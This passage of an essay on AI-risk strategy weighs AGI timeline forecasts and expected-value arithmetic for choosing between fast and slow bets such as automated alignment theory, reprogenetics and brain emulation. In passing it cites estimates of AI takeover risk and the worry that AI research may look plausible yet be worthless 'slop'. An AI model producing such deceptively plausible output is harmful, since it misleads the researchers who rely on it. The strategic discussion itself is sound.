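Two of the people who wrote that warning, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, also co-founded Resolution, which is betting on automated theory. They think superintelligence may arrive within a few years and hope that proofs and experiments together will catch more false progress than either would alone. They say they aren't confident that automation will work in time, but Coefficient Giving has committed $108 million, with another $52 million if Resolution meets conditions on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Benson-Tilsen says funders turn him down because AGI is too close, yet theorists with equally short timelines can raise large sums if they plan to use AI for much of the work.

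The Alignment Research Center (ARC), another nonprofit, is making a similar bet for partly the opposite reason. It wants to explain how a neural network produces its behaviour well enough to predict what the network will do in new conditions. In *Returning to ARC*, from 2026, its executive director estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI. That is too low to count as pessimism in the sense used here. If the methods break down, the director expects people to gain months or years to find an alternative. But the director also expects human experts to be overwhelmed by emergencies during that time, and AI's conceptual work may still be "slop", so some of the thinking has to happen beforehand.

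The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete, and estimates that its work could cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is wrong, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, which would leave its researchers time to try something else unless AGI is extremely close.

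## How confident to be that AGI is near, and which dates to plan for

Brain emulation and genetic enhancement lose nearly all their value if AGI is certain to arrive within a few years, so anyone choosing between long-shot bets has to decide how much to trust forecasts that it will. Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, both alignment researchers, argued about this in a 2025 dialogue, *Do confident short timelines make sense?* Benson-Tilsen thinks too much of the effort to reduce existential risk goes into plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years. He wanted to know why Demski gave AGI about a 60% chance by 2030. Both meant AI that can do almost anything better than people and could kill everyone, which Benson-Tilsen calls AGI and Demski calls superintelligence.

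### Learned skill and original thinking

In 2018 the first GPT model wrote roughly like a primary-school child, and by 2024 Claude 3 Opus wrote like a graduate student in every subject. Demski argued from this trend that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right at the human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so one would expect progress to stop right there. Demski accepted that this defeated the simple version of his argument.

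Demski's better argument was that AI companies change their methods when the old ones stop producing improvements. A model that only imitates people can't go far beyond them. In 2022 companies began rewarding answers that people prefer, which raises the limit to whatever people can recognise as good. In 2024 they began rewarding reasoning that leads to an answer a computer can check, and people can set checkable tasks far above human ability. Demski thought one or two more changes of this size might be enough to reach AGI.

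Benson-Tilsen doubts that current models can form ideas of their own. A small child works out what a chair is and learns the word later, whereas a language model mostly takes the concept from people's writing. That writing records the results of thought but very little of the process, such as the false starts and the small mental habits people use to discard them. He thinks general intelligence probably requires several ideas that nobody has had yet, and that a growing list of tasks AI can do is weak evidence that those ideas have been found. He compares this to watching carriages go from one horse to eight and concluding that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles became far more powerful only after engineers invented an alternative to horses.

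Demski replied that creativity comes in degrees and that models already have a little. He worried that people would keep redefining it as whatever AI can't yet do. He also argued that AI could speed up the arrival of superintelligence without being very creative. In his example, a professor may have a design that takes graduate students 30 years to build. If AI cut that to a few weeks, researchers could try all the untested ideas in the field and combine the ones that work. Benson-Tilsen doubted that this would more than double the speed of the research that matters, because most researchers never have even one idea of the kind it needs, however much spare time they have.

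Someone at an earlier live debate had suggested that Demski was making a mistake optimists make about AI safety, fixing each known flaw and assuming that no others will appear. Demski answered that making AI more capable differs from making it safe, because a capabilities team can fail and try again as often as it likes, while a safety team may get only one chance with a superintelligence.

By the end, Demski had lowered his estimate for 2030 to about 30%, while Benson-Tilsen stayed at 0.5–1%. Demski admitted that for several years his timeline had depended heavily on whom he had talked to last. He expected superintelligence in decades after talking with Benson-Tilsen, and in less than ten years after talking with Kokotajlo. His final figure may therefore partly reflect whom he was talking to, as well as the arguments.

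### Whether a new date would change their work

Neither man says in the dialogue that he would change projects if he changed his mind about the date. Benson-Tilsen does think dates affect what other people do. He says that estimating a 25% chance of AGI by 2030, or probably even 10%, is "strategically bad" because people who believe it will neglect work that takes longer. He concedes that his own project, reprogenetics, is almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years. But in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* he writes that if AGI comes in five years, everyone dies. He thinks people who can't help on that schedule should work on something that could help in 20 or 50 years. So a nearer date would give him little reason to switch projects, because he sees no good alternative.

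Demski's priorities seem more sensitive to dates. After listening to a podcast in which Kokotajlo described his forecast, he argued for developing a safer kind of AI that would be almost ready to use in the critical period. He thought this would be much more useful than a few rough ideas for AI to elaborate. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, written in February 2025, he had taken seriously the possibility that the most likely path to disaster is through AI research that looks plausible but is worthless. Both men want all AGI research to stop, whatever the date.

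Their forecasts also differ less for slow bets than the figures for 2030 suggest. Like Shulman, Demski expects the yearly chance to drop sharply once spending on computing stops growing so fast, which he thinks will happen by about 2030. Suppose it drops to 3% a year. If the chance of superintelligence by 2030 is 30%, the chance that it still hasn't arrived by 2050, when the first genetically enhanced children might start contributing, is

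0.7 × 0.97^20 = 38%

Starting from 60% by 2030, the answer is 22%. Demski could have kept his original forecast and still seen some point in Benson-Tilsen's project.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Prominent forecasts have become shorter since then, but they are for different kinds of AGI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after that (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). In September 2026 he was still comfortable with the 50% estimate (CNA, *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*), but by late November his provisional estimate was 65%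 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*).

His co-founder Demis Hassabis uses a stricter definition of AGI. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, the AI critic Gary Marcus quotes him from January 2026 as requiring every human cognitive ability, including coming up with a breakthrough conjecture and not just settling one. Hassabis then thought such a system was five to ten years away. In October he said two to three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. If Legg's estimate of the gap between minimal and full AGI still stands, Hassabis now expects full AGI a few years sooner than Legg does. Marcus agrees with what Hassabis said in January and expects no AGI this decade. Hassabis has also acknowledged using some urgent language to get governments and the public to take AI more seriously, which is a reason to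 give his public statements a little less weight.

Other forecasters estimate when AI will automate AI research. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters and deliberately conservative assumptions. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* nearly doubles its author's earlier probability of full automation by the end of 2028. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that he had reluctantly come to believe that AI research would soon be automated end to end.

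| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people do | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI with every human cognitive ability | 2028 or 2029 |
| Redwood Research | Full automation of AI research and development | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030 |
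| METR | Automation of over 99% of AI research and development | Median late 2032 |
| Ord, early 2026 | AI that transforms civilisation | Median 2038 |
| Benson-Tilsen, before the dialogue | AI that affects the world as humanity does, by working out how to work things out | Median about 2075 |

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen within six months usually took six to 18 months. By September 2026, models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems. Todd, who was more bullish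 than most, had expected 32% by the end of the year.

Forecasters had done better the year before. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40%, against an actual 40.7%, although the forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, the most influential older forecast, put AGI in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that this date was about 20 years too late, though the report was right about the importance of computing power.

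That judgement compares an old forecast with newer ones, since AGI hasn't arrived, and Todd's scores are for milestones along the way. The record is a good reason to move one's dates earlier, but we can't infer from it how much progress AGI still requires, which is what Demski and Benson-Tilsen disagree about.

Useful AI agents are more direct evidence. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed agents as slop and thought it would take ten years to make them work. Two months later he described them as a powerful alien tool. Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, found no progress on the obstacles that sceptics had named, such as models' inability to keep learning after training. More data and computing power seem to have been enough to make agents useful. This fits Demski's expectation that companies can get past many apparent limits without a deep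 new idea.

One sceptic who commented on the 2025 dialogue thought agency was a better test than creativity, because models were then running a vending-machine business worse than a teenager would. The sceptic said they would accept short timelines if models could do realistic software tasks that take people more than 8 to 16 hours. Wiblin reports that by July 2026 the best models often completed tasks of 12 to 24 hours.

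Whether that meets the condition depends on what counts as "realistic". The tasks are well specified and a computer can check most of the results, and AI improves fastest on work of this kind. METR's rule of thumb is that a model that succeeds at half the tasks of a given length fails about a third of them on every attempt. Wiblin also found that models still struggled with messier work, such as managing a real shop. The commenter would have good reason to move towards short timelines, but perhaps not all the way to the 75% they had promised.

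### How each side reads the mathematics

In 2025 Demski complained that when he asked a model to prove a new theorem, it usually assumed what it was supposed to prove. He guessed that training had made models too eager to give people what they asked for, and that better training would fix this. By July 2026 AI had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, as Fortune (2026) reported, and in November it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months.

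Demski's argument gives reason to expect something like this, because computers can check proofs, so companies can train on them almost without limit. He also predicted that, to keep improving, models would eventually have to invent new abstractions as they reasoned. He could now say that memory and routine are unlikely to have been enough to solve problems that defeated mathematicians for a century.

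Benson-Tilsen had made a different prediction, that over the next few years language models probably wouldn't independently come up with many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own. Proving theorems doesn't count against this. He expects AI to make large gains wherever there is a lot of routine manipulation, and he regards those gains as at most a faint sign of general intelligence. He would be alarmed if mathematicians started taking concepts straight from a model's reasoning and building theories on them.

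In August, Schneier's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* gave some support to this reading by sorting the AI results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. The share of counterexamples has since turned out to be smaller than it looked. djbinder found that among the 300 most-discussed problems, they made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the past decade. New uses of known techniques are harder to judge, since most human proofs also combine known techniques. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes mathematicians who thought an earlier result showed that AI could have "original ingenious ideas".

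Daniel Litt, a mathematician who bet against AI at odds of three to one, now expects to lose. In Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he still asks whether a language model could invent a concept like the scheme, which is central to modern algebraic geometry. Hassabis defines AGI by a similar test. Hassabis and Benson-Tilsen therefore agree fairly closely about what AI is missing, but Hassabis expects it within three years, while Benson-Tilsen expected it to take decades.

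The two sides can accept every result and still disagree widely about whether AGI is near. Suppose a year like 2026 is five times as likely if current methods will soon lead to AGI as if they won't. Someone who started out 30% confident that they will should move to 68%, but someone who started at 1% should move only to about 5%. If the second person thinks such a year is only one and a half times as likely, their estimate should rise to about 1.5%.

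Even so, 0.5–1% by 2030 now looks too low. It barely allows for the possibility that Benson-Tilsen has misjudged how much original thought these proofs required, and people who know the mathematics well disagree about that. His more modest claim, that nobody should be over 80% sure of AGI within 15 years, is easier to defend, and his project depends only on that claim.

### Why people with the same timeline back different bets

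People who agree on the probability of each AGI date can still disagree about which dates to plan for. Forethought defines leverage as the impact a strategy would have if AGI arrived at a particular time. To compare two periods, a person multiplies the leverage in each by the chance that AGI arrives then. For work to prevent AI takeover, leverage is the reduction in the chance of a takeover multiplied by the value of the future without one.

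In this invented example, three people agree that AGI has a 30% chance of arriving around 2028, a 40% chance around 2035 and a 30% chance around 2045. They also agree that a future without takeover would be worth 1.3 times as much in the 2035 case as in the 2028 case, and 0.7 times as much in the 2045 case. These ratios are close to one Forethought author's estimates for 2027, 2035 and 2045. The first number in each cell is how much the person's work would reduce the risk of takeover, in hundredths of a percentage point. The second is the first multiplied by the probability and relative value of that case.

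| Person | Around 2028 | Around 2035 | Around 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher who can start today | 10 → 3.0 | 4 → 2.1 | 2 → 0.4 |
| Large donor | 2 → 0.6 | 6 → 3.1 | 4 → 0.8 |
| Pessimist who thinks only slow work can succeed | 0.1 → 0.03 | 1 → 0.5 | 8 → 1.7 |

The researcher should plan for 2028, the donor for 2035 and the pessimist for 2045, even though they agree about when AGI will come.

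Two authors writing for Forethought argued in January 2026 that early dates don't necessarily have the most leverage, though they accepted the usual reasons for thinking so, which are that few people are prepared for early dates and that a takeover is more likely. They estimated that a future without takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if AI research became fully automatic around 2035 instead of 2027, mainly because very rapid progress makes it easier for a few people to seize power. They expected the value to fall again by 2045, as authoritarian governments gained influence. If 2027 and 2035 are equally likely, someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case should plan for 2027 only if they could cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in that case.

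Experienced researchers who can start immediately may well pass that test. Donors probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two. The authors had little trust in their own numbers, and wrote that on a different day they might have ranked the early case highest.

This is a weaker argument for the slowest bets than their backers might hope. The latest date in Forethought's scenarios is 2045, and the first enhanced children would probably not be contributing by then. On Schons's optimistic schedule, the first human emulation would arrive in about 2045 or slightly later. A donor who plans for 2035 has a reason to pay for projects that take five or ten years, but needs some other reason to pay for one that takes 25.

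### Planning for a wide spread of dates

Ord's *Broad Timelines* gives one possible reason. He argues that when so many well-informed people disagree, nobody is in a position to dismiss most of them, so everyone should spread their probability over a wide range of dates. His own 80% range for transformative AI is three to a hundred years from now. He expects the uncertainty to last until it is too late to prepare, so people have to act without knowing how much time they have.

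Planning for later dates also means planning for a different world. Ord suggests that by 2035 a crash may have ruined today's leading AI companies, China may be making its own advanced chips, and high unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. The public may also have stopped listening to people who warned of disaster in the 2020s. He would therefore put less effort into plans that depend on the people now in power. He also points out that slow projects can grow. For example, Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage donations to effective charities, has more than 10,000 members.

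Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 shows how much the spread matters. Although his median was only about four years away, he left a 10% chance that AI as good as top experts was more than 25 years away. Take the invented bets A and C from the first section, which need 3 and 25 years and have a 2% and a 20% chance of working if ready in time. Kokotajlo gave about a 28% chance that such AI would arrive before the next US presidential term begins in January 2029, roughly when A would be ready. On his forecast, the two bets are worth

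A: 0.72 × 2% = 1.4%

C: 0.10 × 20% = 2.0%

A constant yearly hazard with the same four-year median would make A worth 1.2% and C only 0.3%. A well-known advocate of short timelines could reasonably choose the 25-year project if he believed the 20%. But the whole case for C depends on that last tenth of his probability, and it is hard to know how much of it comes from evidence rather than general caution.

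One writer, replying to Ord's essay, agrees that timelines should be broad but argues that most people should still focus on the early part of the range. The writer gives full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The writer argues that scenarios where AGI comes early are more neglected and more dangerous, and that they are easier to plan for because less will have changed. Work aimed at early dates also tends to remain useful if AGI comes late, more so than the reverse.

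The point about remaining useful holds for safety testing or policy, but it is little help to someone choosing a slow project. A person who spends ten years on short-term work and then starts on genetic enhancement will finish ten years later than if they had started at once.

A project doesn't always help more when the danger is greater. Suppose it multiplies the odds of survival by 1.1. It adds 0.8 percentage points if the chance of survival was 90%, 2.4 points if it was 50%, but only 0.1 points if it was 1%. The reply and a pessimist could both predict AGI by 2031 and draw opposite conclusions, because the reply considers an early arrival dangerous and the pessimist considers it nearly hopeless.

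Donors also need to consider what other donors are doing. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen explains how even a correct forecast can lead to the wrong mix of projects. If ten donors with $10 million each all rank a fast project slightly above a slow one, the fast project gets $100 million and the slow one gets nothing, even though the last $10 million would probably have achieved more in the slow one. Ord suspects that something like this is happening among people who work on AI risk, and that they are betting on early AGI rather than just hedging against it. Another commenter on his essay disagreed and thought they did too little to prepare for short timelines, because they put too little effort into slowing AI down.

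### Planning for the dates on which success is possible

Delaney proposes aiming at the worlds a person could still save. This applies the idea of leverage to someone who expects to fail, but it can sound like choosing a forecast because it is comforting.

A person can expect AGI in 2030 and still work on a plan for 2050, much as someone with a serious illness can expect to die of it and still save for retirement. Benson-Tilsen writes that everyone dies if AGI comes in five years, but he adds in the same post that this doesn't make early AGI any less likely. It would be a mistake to tell governments, or oneself, that AGI is probably far away just because the plan only works if it is.

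Estimates of what fast work could achieve are more open to wishful thinking than estimates of when AGI will arrive. Suppose a pessimist gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving within ten years, and slow work would raise the chance of survival by 1 percentage point if AGI comes later. Slow work then adds an expected 0.1 × 1, or 0.1 points. If fast work would add 0.01 points in the early case, it adds an expected 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009 points, and slow work is about 11 times better. If fast work would add 0.2 points in the early case, it adds an expected 0.18 points, which makes it the better choice. Nobody can measure the difference between 0.01 and 0.2, and a person who has already spent years on a slow project will find it easier to believe the lower figure. Segerie suspected something similar of theorists who welcomed Nesov's argument.

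People who prefer quick results face the opposite temptation. The reply to Ord lists psychological benefits among the reasons to focus on early dates, since people think more concretely about the near future. Concrete thinking may improve their work, but it may also make a three-year project look more promising than it is.

A planner can also go wrong by assuming several convenient things at once. Suppose a slow plan succeeds only if AGI doesn't arrive before 2050, the enhancement technique works, the public accepts it, and the enhanced people can solve alignment. If the chances are 20%, 50%, 50% and 20%, the plan has a 1% chance of success. Someone who assumes the first three and quotes the remaining 20% overstates the plan's chance of success by a factor of 20. Planning for a late date is reasonable only if the planner still accounts for the probability of that date and of everything else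 the plan needs.

Demski's changing estimates show another difficulty with backing a slow bet. If he had chosen a new project each time a conversation moved his forecast from decades to years, he could never have finished one that took 20 years. Someone starting such a project would do better to decide beforehand what evidence would make them stop, including evidence about whether any faster project could work.
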